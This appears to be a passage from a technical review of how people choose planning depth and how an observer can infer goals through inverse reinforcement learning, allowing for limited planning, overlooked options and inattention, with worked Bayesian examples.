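In each version, the order that suited the task predicted people's clicks better than the other two, so people were not relying on a single method. When the researchers let the simpler rules combine freely, the optimal model still predicted clicks best in two of the three versions. In the third, where large rewards could lie anywhere, best-first search with a stopping rule did clearly better.

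In the earlier experiments, people could click only on circles next to the start or next to one they had already revealed. The third experiment, with 291 people, removed this restriction. When the largest rewards lay at the end, people tended to click there first and work backwards. But when rewards were equally large everywhere, they clicked in forward order 92.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for the optimal policy. Planning forwards was almost as good as the optimal policy, so this habit did them little harm.

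The fourth experiment showed the same preference among 93 people who planned a road trip by typing in the names of cities to see hotel prices. They broke the forward order only 7.2 per cent of the time, and did so more often when it was worth more. Perhaps people find it harder to imagine a journey backwards. If so, an observer would need to allow for some looks taking more effort than others.

Across the four experiments, the optimal model predicted people best in seven of eight environments. This is strong evidence that people can choose sensibly what to look at, but the conditions made choosing easier. The screen kept every revealed value in view, so people had little to remember, and they practised with immediate feedback. The three-second wait also gave everyone an obvious reason to limit their looking. In ordinary planning, the burden of thinking further is internal and may differ between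 people. A later section covers how an observer can estimate it.

### Time pressure, difficulty and practice

Other experiments have tested whether people vary their planning depth when they don't have to click. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles that required planning through one to eight subgoals, and found that people tended to start with a plan of the minimum depth the puzzle needed. Chess players seem to adjust similarly. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an analysis of 12.5 million online games in which players spent more time on positions where a chess program gained more from deep search, and stronger players did this more.

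An agent that plans only a few steps ahead still has to estimate the value of what comes after them. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, propose that people draw this estimate from memory. Their "plan-until-habit" agent adds the rewards it foresees over the first k steps to the value it has learned to expect from then on. It acts from habit alone when k is 0 and plans everything when k is large.

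They tested this with a game of two choices in a row. Each choice usually led to one screen but led to another 30 per cent of the time, and one of four final screens held a point. The point stayed on the same screen for about five rounds before moving. What a player should do after winning a point depends on how far ahead they plan:

| How the player reached the point | Plans both steps | Plans one step, then uses habit | Habit alone |
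|---|---|---|---|
| Usual outcome, then unusual | Change first choice | Repeat it | Repeat it |
| Unusual outcome, then unusual | Repeat it | Change first choice | Repeat it |

Fifteen people had two seconds for each response and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. Both groups' first choices looked like a mixture of planning both steps and planning one step, with no sign of pure habit. The hurried group relied significantly more on one-step planning. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 15 people and one of the four comparisons between them showed no difference. Its direction is what one would expect if delay carried a greater penalty.

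*Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* reports that making the outcomes of some moves more uncertain did not change how far ahead people planned, although uncertainty should also discourage deep planning because a surprise can make a long plan useless. People planned further when they had more moves to make, and older adults planned about 0.3 fewer steps ahead than younger adults.

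The effect of practice is harder to predict. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues studied a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a model that searches ahead, abandons unpromising lines of play and sometimes overlooks features of the board. The estimated planning depth of 30 laboratory players rose by about one move over five sessions. Depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile app. The laboratory players gained 90 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features.

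By contrast, the model in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* predicts that practice makes planning shallower. As an agent's remembered values become more accurate, it has less to gain from looking further ahead.

Both effects make sense in terms of the value of computation. Practice can make looking ahead easier, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experts recognise important features faster and so examine more positions in the same time. Practice can also make looking ahead less useful, if it teaches the agent what usually follows. The second effect probably dominates on a familiar walk to work, while the first may dominate in a board game that keeps producing new positions. An observer therefore can't infer a person's planning depth from their experience without considering the task.

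Deeper planning didn't always improve play. When van Opheusden and colleagues raised the time limit from 5 to 20 seconds per move, players' estimated planning depth increased by about 0.6 moves, but they played no better. Judging by the fitted model, they also overlooked more features, which cancelled the benefit of planning deeper.

These depths are estimated by fitting a model to people's moves, so their absolute values depend on the model. The main version gives depths of four to six moves, which is more than players report. Another version, which stops searching once its decision is unlikely to change, gives lower estimates, but researchers can't determine its stopping threshold from the moves alone. Estimated depth increased with practice across a range of thresholds, so claims about changes in depth are more reliable than claims about the exact number of moves.

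### Stopping at a loss

Some people stop thinking ahead at the wrong point even when it costs them money. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 people plan sequences of two to eight moves among six states. Some moves brought a large loss (70, 100 or 140, depending on the group) but could lead to a gain of 140. People in the 140 group could always find an equally good sequence that avoided the loss, while in the other groups avoiding it often meant giving up money.

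People in every group tended to avoid such sequences. An observer who assumed that they had planned to the end would infer that they hated losses. Huys and colleagues compared this explanation with "pruning", in which people stop examining a sequence when they reach a large loss and never consider the gain that follows. They found that people treated losses as about 1.4 times as important as equal gains, but pruning improved the fit even after they allowed for this. Adding loss aversion to their best pruning model did not improve the fit.

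The best model, which also included a learned attraction to places that had given high rewards before, correctly predicted 91 per cent of choices, against 77 per cent for a model that planned to the end. These choices largely reflect habits of thought, though they can look like preferences.

Pruning is also evidence against fully adaptive planning. If people weighed the value of looking past a loss, they should have pruned less when pruning did more harm. But the estimated tendency to prune did not differ between the groups, and people lost the most in the group where pruning was most harmful. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex triggered by large losses.

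The reflex plausibly works well outside the laboratory, where a disastrous first step seldom leads to anything good. But defending it on those grounds requires some independent evidence about which environment shaped it.

The 2022 experiments seem to suggest the opposite, since people looked past early losses to find large rewards at the end of a path. But those losses were only 1 point each, so they may have been too small to trigger the reflex.

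### Running a farm on another planet

In the tasks so far, nothing changes while a person is thinking. In *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit*, Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2020) used a simulated farm that keeps changing by itself. Participants had ten rounds to bring five measures of the farm's condition close to a target by adjusting inputs such as nutrients and pesticides. The analysis included 111 people.

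Participants' median score was 116, while an optimal planner's was 4.7. Scores combined the remaining distance from the target with a penalty for the inputs, so lower was better. Prystawski and colleagues compared the optimal planner with models that ignored some of the connections between variables, planned only one round ahead, or did both. They estimated that these limited models best described more than 97 per cent of people, and the optimal planner at most about 1 per cent. As the limited models predicted, people adjusted fewer inputs at a time than was optimal, typically two instead of four, and the size of their adjustments varied more from round to round. However, contrary to a further prediction, people did no better in the situations that were easier for a limited model.

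The comparison shows that limits matter, but it is weaker evidence about how people choose a planning depth. Every model looked either one round ahead or all ten, and none set its depth by weighing the benefit of looking further. The one-round models are resource-rational only in that they do the best they can within a limit the researchers imposed. The models of limited attention are closer to resource rationality, because they choose which connections to consider by weighing performance against a penalty for each one, much as an agent chooses a construal. People whom the attention model fitted best also scored better than those whom the one-round model fitted best (112 against 162, where lower is better), so leaving out details may have been a better way to save effort than looking only one round ahead.

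Planning depth varies with the situation as well as the person, so an observer who assigns each person one fixed depth will sometimes be wrong. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let planning depth vary from state to state while they estimate the reward function. A later section examines their method.

### Doesn't deciding how much to think also take thought?

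Calculating the value of computation itself takes computation, and an agent that must first decide whether that calculation is worthwhile faces an infinite regress. In the spider task, the web has only eight routes, but the meta-level problem of choosing which circles to reveal has more than four billion possible states. Solving that problem to save effort on choosing a route would take far more effort than it saved.

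The usual reply, which Lieder and Griffiths make about heuristics in general, is that people learn a policy over many tasks and then apply it without recalculating how much to think each time, which ends the regress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning when to stop takes effort equivalent to 1,000 points and saves 2 points on each later decision. The savings equal the effort after 500 decisions. Using the policy might only require following the most promising path until it is well ahead of the others.

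This reply is sound, but it doesn't explain how people find good policies so quickly. Participants in the spider task had a few practice rounds and 25 real ones, and the researchers acknowledge they don't know how people learn so fast in such a large problem. Perhaps people already have most of the policy from similar tasks and only adjust it.

Alternatively, people may estimate the value of a look with a shortcut that takes little computation. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a version of plan-until-habit that uses remembered values to judge whether another look might change the decision. However, models of this kind have relied on the myopic approximation, which values each look as if it were the last. In the 2022 experiments, the myopic model generally earned less than the optimal one and predicted people's clicks poorly. Those experiments drew new rewards in every round, so people had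 no remembered values for particular places. The shortcut may therefore work better in familiar surroundings.

If people do rely on learned policies, their planning depth will suit the tasks they learned from, which may differ from the task the observer is watching. Someone who has learned that nothing good follows a large loss may keep avoiding such losses after the rewards change. An observer who calculates the best depth for the new task alone will expect this person to foresee the gain that follows the loss, and may conclude that they don't want it.

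## Can an observer recover goals by allowing for a simplified view of the task?

An agent may fail to pursue something it wants because its view of the task leaves out the way to get it. An observer who knew that view could correct for this, but the observer can see neither the view nor the goal directly. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) propose inferring both from the same behaviour. They argue that an AI system cannot act on what people value if it misjudges how people see a situation. Their opening example is a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane while waiting to cross the road. An observer who assumes the pedestrian has noticed the lane might conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

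### From one unknown to two

In the Bayesian version of IRL, the observer uses Bayes' rule to calculate P(R | actions), the probability of each reward function R given the agent's actions. The likelihood comes from a noisy-rational agent that plans with the task's true dynamics, T, which are the chances of moving between states. Rane and colleagues add a second unknown, T̃, which stands for the dynamics the agent has in mind:

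P(R, T̃ | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

P(actions | R, T̃) = Π π_(R,T̃)(action | state), over every observed step

Here π_(R,T̃) is the noisy-rational plan of an agent that wants R and believes the task works as T̃ describes. The agent still makes random errors, but relative to the task it imagines. An observer who only wants to know the goal can add up the joint probabilities over every T̃. Standard IRL is the special case in which the observer is certain that T̃ equals T.

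*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) had already studied how to infer an agent's beliefs about dynamics from its behaviour. Rane and colleagues connect the broader idea of inferring an agent's picture of the world to value-guided construal, in which people leave out details to save effort.

### Alice and the bakery

Alice wants a coffee. She much prefers a family bakery to a fast-food shop, where she would have to queue and overpay, and she will go any distance to the bakery if she thinks she can get in. The bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. She could cut through the unlocked ones, but she doesn't realise that any are unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food shop. An observer who assumes that she knows about the unlocked buildings will conclude that she prefers the fast-food shop.

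Rane and colleagues turned this story into grids with notched blocks, similar to the mazes that Ho, Cohen and Griffiths used to study habits of construal. The dark squares of each block represent locked buildings, and the light squares, or notches, represent unlocked ones. Each grid has a pink goal and a yellow goal. Each simulated agent either knew that it could walk through notches or treated every block as solid, and preferred either the pink or the yellow goal. In each of these four scenarios, an agent walked through three grids, giving 12 paths.

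In the hard scenario, the agent prefers pink and ignores the notches. One grid has a path to the pink goal that avoids the notches, and the agent takes it. In the other two grids, the only paths to pink go through notches, so the agent goes to yellow instead. Rane and colleagues found that a reward-only observer, which assumes the agent sees the true task, inferred with confidence that the agent preferred yellow. A joint observer, which infers the reward and the construal together, correctly inferred that the agent preferred pink, even though it had gone to pink in only one of the three grids. When the agents understood notches, the two methods did equally well.

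A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows where the difference comes from. Suppose an agent that sees a way to both goals goes to its favourite 95 per cent of the time, and an agent that sees a way to only one goal always goes there. The probability of the observed walks is then:

| The agent | Grid 1: goes to pink | Grid 2: goes to yellow | Grid 3: goes to yellow | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
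| Prefers pink, uses notches | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Prefers yellow, uses notches | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| Prefers pink, ignores notches | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Prefers yellow, ignores notches | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The reward-only observer considers only agents that use notches, and gets odds of 19 to 1 in favour of yellow. The joint observer starts with equal probabilities for all four kinds of agent, and gets odds of 10 to 1 in favour of pink. The reward-only observer is confident only because one of its two explanations is much worse than the other, though both are poor. An agent that prefers yellow and uses notches would take these three walks only about 1 time in 22, whereas one that prefers pink and ignores notches would nearly always take them.

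The joint observer relies heavily on the grid where the agent could reach pink without notches. Without the agent's walk in that grid, the joint observer would give pink a probability of about 35 per cent, since an agent that ignores notches would go to yellow in the other two grids whatever it preferred. That estimate would still be much more accurate than the reward-only observer's, which would favour yellow by 361 to 1.

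### Does wanting something make people notice it?

The calculation assumed that agents overlook notches equally often whichever goal they prefer. But value-guided construal implies that agents who prefer the pink goal overlook them less often, because they have a good reason to look for a way in, while agents who prefer the yellow goal would gain little from looking.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95 per cent of agents who prefer pink use the notches, compared with 30 per cent of those who prefer yellow. After the same three walks, the joint observer then gives pink a probability of only 51 per cent. The walks closely fit an agent that prefers pink and ignores the notches, but the new numbers make such agents rare. Applying the theory behind the joint model literally can therefore remove most of the model's advantage in the hard scenario.

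How much this matters depends on why people overlook things. If they ignore notches out of habit, as many participants did in the experiments by Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, their failure to notice a way in is weaker evidence that they didn't want to get there. Because P(R, T̃) is a joint prior, an observer can treat the construal as dependent on the goal or independent of it, but the equation doesn't specify which prior to use.

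In the simulations, Rane and colleagues supplied the two construals by hand rather than deriving them from the effort of noticing a notch. Their results are therefore good evidence that an observer should allow for a partial view of the task, but weaker evidence that this view is resource-rational, because an agent that had never learned about notches would have walked the same paths.

### What human observers concluded

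Rane and colleagues also showed 100 people replays of the 12 paths. For each of the four walkers, participants then judged, true or false, whether the walker realised that they could go through notches and whether the walker preferred the pink goal to the yellow one.

| Walker | Participants who inferred the preference correctly |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
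| Doesn't understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |

In the hard scenario, 70 per cent of participants said that the walker preferred pink. That share is well above chance, and a reward-only observer would have concluded the opposite. Only 2 per cent said pink when the walker ignored notches and preferred yellow. In the conference version of the paper, Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024) tested this difference and found it far too large to be due to chance. Participants were evidently doing more than counting visits, which would have favoured yellow both times.

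Rane and colleagues also compared people's judgements about rewards with the two models' judgements. The correlation was 0.970 for the joint model and 0.757 for the reward-only model. These correlations are much weaker evidence than the 70 per cent figure, partly because each rests on only four points, one per scenario. By the usual approximation, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.13 to almost 1 for the joint model and from about −0.75 to almost 1 for the reward-only model, so the correlations barely distinguish the two. A model can also score 0.757 while being confidently wrong in the one scenario designed to test it.

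The instructions also made the task easier by explaining that notches can be hard to see, that walkers might not be paying attention to them, and that a goal might therefore seem inaccessible. They added that everyone goes to their preferred goal if they think they can. Like the joint model, participants had the right candidate construals before they saw any test path. Even with this help, 30 per cent got the hard scenario wrong. The study shows that most people can use such a list, but not that they would have come up with it unprompted.

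More recent work suggests that people think about other minds in this way. *People Reconstruct Others’ Cognitive Processes by Representing Their Minds as Computational Systems* reports six experiments in which people judged, among other things, what someone was thinking about and whether they had been distracted. People seemed to estimate how demanding a problem was by thinking about it themselves, then adjusting for differences between themselves and the other person. An artificial observer might similarly find candidate construals by attempting the task and recording which details were easy to miss.

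### How much damage can the wrong picture do?

Besides the simulations, Rane and colleagues give a mathematical limit on what an observer can lose by ignoring construals. Imagine two learners who watch the same agent, infer a reward function, and then act on it in the true task. One allows for the agent's construal and the other assumes that the agent saw the true task. The difference between the total rewards they can expect is at most

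γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. |R|max is the size of the largest reward or penalty in a single step. The last term measures the mismatch between the true and imagined dynamics. For each state and action, it adds up the differences between the true and imagined probabilities of every next state, then takes the largest of these sums.

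The limit rises in proportion to the mismatch, and it rises very quickly as γ approaches 1, when distant rewards matter most. Rane and colleagues conclude that the risk of ignoring construals grows rapidly too. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, and the actual loss can be zero.

For mazes like Alice's, the limit is also too high to be informative. Stepping into a notch succeeds with probability 1 in the true task and 0 in the imagined one, where the agent stays put. The differences add up to 2, the most the mismatch can ever be. One overlooked notch in a corner that nobody visits therefore gives the same limit as a completely mistaken map. And since no plan can earn more than |R|max / (1 − γ) or less than minus that amount, two plans can never differ by more than 2|R|max / (1 − γ). With |R|max set to 1 and a single overlooked notch, the figures are:

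| γ | Limit from the formula | Largest possible difference between any two plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 19,800 | 200 |

For any γ above 0.5, the formula permits losses that could never happen.

The limit comes from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, who studied experts acting in a different environment from the learner's, such as someone driving another kind of car. Both papers call the limit tight. But in Viano and colleagues' supporting example, the loss is γ / (1 − γ) times the mismatch, so it grows with one factor of 1 / (1 − γ) instead of two.

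Applying the result to construals also takes an extra step, because Alice acts in the real city and only imagines a different one. Her path is the same in both cities while she walks round blocks that she wrongly thinks are solid, but the difference matters when an agent bumps into something it left out of its construal.

The simulations are therefore better evidence of harm than the formula is. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows more generally that very mild errors in the observer's model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

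### When nobody lists the construals

Rane and colleagues acknowledge that two hand-written construals would be inadequate in the real world, which has countless features a person might overlook. Even with only 20 objects, each of which an agent may notice or ignore, there are 2²⁰ construals, or about a million. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that ordinary IRL already has to solve the planning problem repeatedly to find a reward function that fits. An observer who considered ten reward functions with every construal would have to compute over ten million plans.

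An observer can reduce computation by avoiding new planning for each construal. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* uses a neural network that has already learned to drive, and hides some vehicles from its input to see how a driver who overlooked them would behave. Its driving experiments still let the simulated driver notice only one vehicle at a time, so a scene with 15 vehicles has 15 construals instead of 32,768. The observer also knows the reward function in advance, and the paper leaves inferring rewards and attention together to future work.

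Findings from psychology could shorten the list of construals an observer has to consider. If people notice neighbouring objects together, as da Silva Castanheira and colleagues found, the observer can give low probability to construals that pick out scattered details. The just-in-time model of Chen and colleagues might make the list unnecessary, because the observer could run the model once for each possible goal and see which construal it builds. But an agent that checks each imagined step against the maze would probably discover a notch on its way to the pink goal. The observer could reproduce Alice's mistake only if somebody thought to add a habit of treating buildings as solid.

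Language models can now suggest such possibilities. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses one to propose a few hypotheses about what an agent perceives, believes and wants, and to estimate the probabilities that connect them. The method discards unlikely hypotheses and applies Bayes' rule to the rest. It also chooses which mental states to include, adding one only if the gain in certainty outweighs a penalty for complexity. Zhang and colleagues report that it did better than earlier methods on several tests of reasoning about other minds.

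That rule for adding mental states could fail in the case that Rane and colleagues constructed. In the simplified calculation above, the reward-only observer was 95 per cent sure of the wrong answer, and the joint observer was 91 per cent sure of the right one. Adding what the agent noticed to the model would reduce certainty and increase complexity, so the rule would leave it out unless the language model's first proposal already contained it. A rule based on how well each model predicts the behaviour would include it, because the joint model makes the three walks about 11 times as probable with equal priors.

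What the person says could also help. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses people's instructions to a robot to work out which parts of a scene matter to the task they want done. However, it assumes the person is noisily rational, and what matters to someone may differ from what they have noticed. If Alice asked for directions to the bakery, an observer would learn her goal but not whether she knew about the unlocked buildings.

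An observer could also plan for the worst case without identifying the construal. Viano and colleagues train a learner against an imaginary opponent who takes over a fixed share of its moves. In grids where random jumps disturbed up to 20 per cent of moves, this worked better than standard IRL when the mismatch was large, and sometimes slightly worse when it was small. But the opponent's share has to be at least half the mismatch to cover it. Overlooking a single notch creates a mismatch of 2, so the opponent would have to control every move and the learner could achieve nothing.

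Work from late 2026 leaves much of this open. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) assumes that people always act rationally and uses hand-written candidate behaviours, leaving automatic generation to future work. *Who Knows What* (2026) notes that earlier methods reconstruct an agent's perspective but don't specify which of the evidence available to the agent should affect the likelihood of each hypothesis about its mind. In Alice's case, the observer would have to decide whether to treat an unlocked door in plain view as something she knew about.

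## When an agent passes over a good option, is it ignorance, inattention or indifference?

An agent can pass over a good option for more than one reason. Suppose a commuter walks home along a street every evening and passes a gate to a park path that would save five minutes. The commuter may not know that the gate is unlocked. They may know, having used the path last summer, but not think of it when they set off. Or they may have thought about the path and decided that they like the street better.

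The walk home looks the same in every case, but an observer who wants to help should give an ignorant commuter the missing fact, remind an inattentive one of what they already know, and leave an indifferent one alone.

### One walk home says very little

Let b(o) be the probability the agent gives to option o being available, c the construal it plans with, and Q(o) the value of o to the agent. The explanations are then:

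- **Ignorance:** b(o) is close to 0. The option is missing from the agent's beliefs, so no plan includes it.
- **Inattention:** b(o) is high, but c leaves o out. The agent knows about the option and plans without it.
- **Indifference:** b(o) is high and c includes o, but Q(o) is lower than the value of what the agent does instead. The agent has considered the option and doesn't want it.

Suppose the observer begins with equal probabilities for ignorance, inattention and indifference. A commuter who believes the gate is locked always skips it. One who tends not to think of the gate skips it 80 per cent of the time. One who prefers the street skips it 95 per cent of the time and occasionally takes the path on a whim. After a single walk along the street, Bayes' rule gives about 36 per cent for ignorance, 29 per cent for inattention and 35 per cent for indifference, which is hardly different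 from the initial third for each.

Observing more walks of the same kind is of limited help. After five in a row, the probabilities are about 48 per cent for ignorance, 16 per cent for inattention and 37 per cent for indifference, so the observer still can't tell whether the commuter is missing a fact or has a preference. Even the drop for inattention depends on assuming that each lapse is independent of the last, but someone who habitually plans without the gate will skip it every evening.

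Ignorance, by contrast, tends to fade with time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* models an observer who watches an agent that is still learning its task. The agent may act badly at first, but either its average loss from not knowing the best policy shrinks to zero, or its behaviour settles into the Boltzmann pattern. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward under these assumptions, and proves that no guarantee is possible in other cases. If the commuter has had many chances to see other people use the gate, ignorance becomes a less plausible explanation.

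Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps used IRL to estimate travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, which improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But if most drivers have never heard of a back road, their trips alone would make it look unattractive.

### What else could the observer watch for?

Suppose the council paints the gate bright yellow. The paint makes the gate conspicuous without showing whether it is unlocked. An inattentive commuter now uses it with probability 0.7. One who thinks it is locked might try the handle out of curiosity (0.05), and one who prefers the street might give the path another go (0.1). The observer multiplies these likelihoods by the earlier ones. If the commuter takes the path, inattention becomes much the most probable explanation:

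| What the observer has seen | Ignorance | Inattention | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Commuter skips the gate | 36.4% | 29.1% | 34.5% |
| Gate is painted, commuter uses it | 7.1% | 79.4% | 13.5% |
| Gate is painted, commuter still skips it | 46.5% | 11.7% | 41.8% |
| After that, a sign says "open" and commuter uses it | 73.3% | 18.5% | 8.2% |

If the commuter ignores the paint, inattention becomes unlikely, but ignorance and indifference remain about equally plausible. To tell those two apart, somebody has to give the commuter the missing fact. The last row is based on the assumption that, once there is a sign, a commuter who wants the shortcut uses the gate 80 per cent of the time and one who prefers the street uses it 10 per cent of the time.

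The order of these tests matters because a sign both informs people and catches their eye. If it goes up first, ignorant and inattentive commuters both start using the gate, and the observer can't tell them apart. It also isn't always possible to draw attention to something without adding information. A commuter who had never noticed the gate would learn from the paint that it exists. Commuters might also take the paint as a recommendation.

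The observer could instead change the stakes. Suppose roadworks make the street ten minutes longer. A commuter who had considered both routes may now prefer the park, and an inattentive one has a reason to reconsider the route. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, found in simple experiments that people do adjust their attention to incentives. Now suppose that the path through the park becomes ten minutes shorter instead. A commuter who compares the two routes should respond as strongly as to the roadworks, but one who never thinks about the park won't notice the improvement. A difference between the two responses is therefore a sign of inattention, and economists have based a method on it.

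Tracking the commuter's gaze may not show why they passed over the park. A commuter may look at a gate they believe is locked, and one who decided against the park years ago has no reason to look at it again. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, recommend using eye movements only as a clue to what a person considered, since looking at an option isn't the same as considering it.

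### False beliefs and doughnuts

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes an observer that weighs ignorance against preference as explanations for an agent's choice, and adds temptation as a third. The simulated agent walks through a small grid of streets to eat at a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop or one of two Donut Stores, D1 and D2.

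In one episode, the agent sets off on the shortest route to the cafe but stops to eat at D2, a Donut Store along the way. This is odd if the two Donut Stores are identical, because D1 is closer to the starting point. The agent may not have known that D1 was open. If the stores differ, it may like D2 better. Or it may have meant to eat at the cafe and given in to temptation when it passed D2.

To model giving in, Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how impatient the agent is. With k = 1, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the agent takes the $100. When the same choice is 30 days away, the values are 100/31, or about 3.2, and 110/32, or about 3.4, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. When the day comes, it takes the $100 instead. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee this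 change of mind and takes the shorter route past the doughnuts, while a "sophisticated" agent foresees it and takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid them.

The observer uses Bayes' rule to jointly infer the agent's beliefs, utilities, k, amount of random error, and type (non-discounter, naive discounter or sophisticated discounter). Evans and colleagues gave each unknown a uniform prior and computed the result exactly on a grid of possible values.

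They then compared this observer with people. In the first experiment, 120 participants had already seen the agent go to the cafe twice and knew that it had accurate information. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or took steps to avoid it. In the second, 31 people saw the D2 episode and 40 saw an episode with the longer route, without that background, and wrote their own explanations. They cited false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. A typical explanation of the longer route was that the agent wanted noodles and didn't know that the shop was closed.

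In both episodes, the model's three leading explanations matched the participants'. Temptation scores poorly in the model because it explains the behavior only if the agent likes the cafe enough to set out for it but not enough to walk past the doughnuts. A false belief can do so under a much wider range of tastes.

The third experiment is the most relevant to inferring goals. The agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the cafe once, taking the long way round to avoid the doughnut shop D2. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of 50 people agreed. An observer who did not allow for time inconsistency concluded that the agent preferred doughnuts and put the trip to the cafe down to random error.

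The human figure is imprecise, which makes the match between 59 and 54 per cent less impressive. Evans and colleagues give it a margin of 7 percentage points, but the usual 95 per cent margin for 50 yes-or-no answers is about 14, so the participants may have been evenly split. Still, as in Rane and colleagues' study, many people didn't just count visits.

This observer cannot represent inattention. It treats an agent as not knowing that D1 is open if the agent gives that a probability below 15 per cent. An agent that knew about D1 but didn't think of it would take the same route as an ignorant one, and the observer would have to attribute that route to a false belief or a preference for D2. The difference would matter on the next trip, because an ignorant agent that had since seen D1 open would know about it, while an inattentive agent could easily miss it again.

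### Choosing from the options one has noticed

Economists usually infer preferences by assuming that a person who picks x when y is available likes x at least as much as y. This only works if the person noticed y. Research on consideration sets, the options a chooser looks at, doesn't assume that people notice every available option.

Dropping it completely would leave nothing to infer. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, point out that an observer can always say that a person ignored everything except what they chose, so any preference fits any behaviour. They therefore impose one condition. Write Γ(S) for the set of options a person considers when the menu is S. Γ is an "attention filter" if

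Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S)

Under this condition, removing an option that someone has overlooked doesn't change what they consider. This holds for people who don't know they are missing anything. It also holds for people who sensibly choose what to examine, because if c wasn't worth examining while d was available, losing an unexamined d gives them no reason to examine c. The condition is therefore compatible with resource rationality. It may fail on a crowded shelf, where removing one unnoticed product makes another easier to see.

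Suppose a colleague makes these choices at lunch:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| Pasta, salad, soup | Pasta |
| Pasta, salad | Pasta |
| Salad, soup | Salad |
| Pasta, soup | Soup |

The colleague chooses pasta from the full menu but soup when salad is removed. Under the attention filter, removing salad can change the choice only if the colleague had noticed the salad, and since they chose pasta anyway, they prefer pasta to salad. The observer can't tell how soup ranks. It could be the colleague's favourite, which they overlook whenever salad is on the menu, or their least favourite, which they ordered only because they overlooked the pasta.

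The method therefore depends on people changing their minds in odd ways. When someone's choices are perfectly consistent, an observer can't tell whether they weighed every option or saw only the one they picked.

When the choices do shift, the method can correct a serious mistake. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a shopper who visits only the first aisle of a supermarket. The shopper's order of preference is t, x, z, y, and the shop always puts y and z in the first aisle when it has them. Each aisle holds two products, and x and y are too bulky to share one, so the shopper never buys x while y is in stock. A cautious observer might wrongly conclude that the shopper prefers y to x. With all four products in stock, the shopper buys z. Without y they buy x, and without y or z they buy t. The switch from z to x shows that they prefer z to y, and the switch from x to t shows that they prefer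 x to z, so they must prefer x to y.

Real choices also vary from day to day. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic choice and consideration sets*, allow for this by assuming that a person notices each option a with a fixed probability γ(a), whatever else is on the menu, and then picks the best option noticed. The probability of choosing a is

p(a) = γ(a) × Π (1 − γ(b)), over every available b that the person prefers to a

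Suppose somebody prefers a to b but notices a only 30 per cent of the time and b 90 per cent of the time. They choose a with probability 0.3, b with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and nothing with probability 0.07. Anyone counting choices would say that they like b twice as much. Removing options reveals the truth:

| Change to the menu | Limited attention predicts | Noisy-rational model predicts |
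|---|---|---|
| Remove a | b rises from 63% to 90% | b rises from 63% to 90% |
| Remove b | a stays at 30% | a rises from 30% to 81% |

Under limited attention, removing an inferior option b doesn't change how often the agent chooses a better option a. The noisy-rational model instead divides b's share of choices among the remaining options in proportion to their own shares, and nearly all of it goes to a. With enough repeated choices from different menus, this difference identifies both the preferences and every attention parameter γ.

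The result depends on strong assumptions, including that a person who notices any option will take one. If someone is offered only a and walks away 70 per cent of the time, the model implies that they failed to notice a each time they walked away. The model can represent a person liking a less than b, but not preferring nothing to a, so it excludes one common form of indifference.

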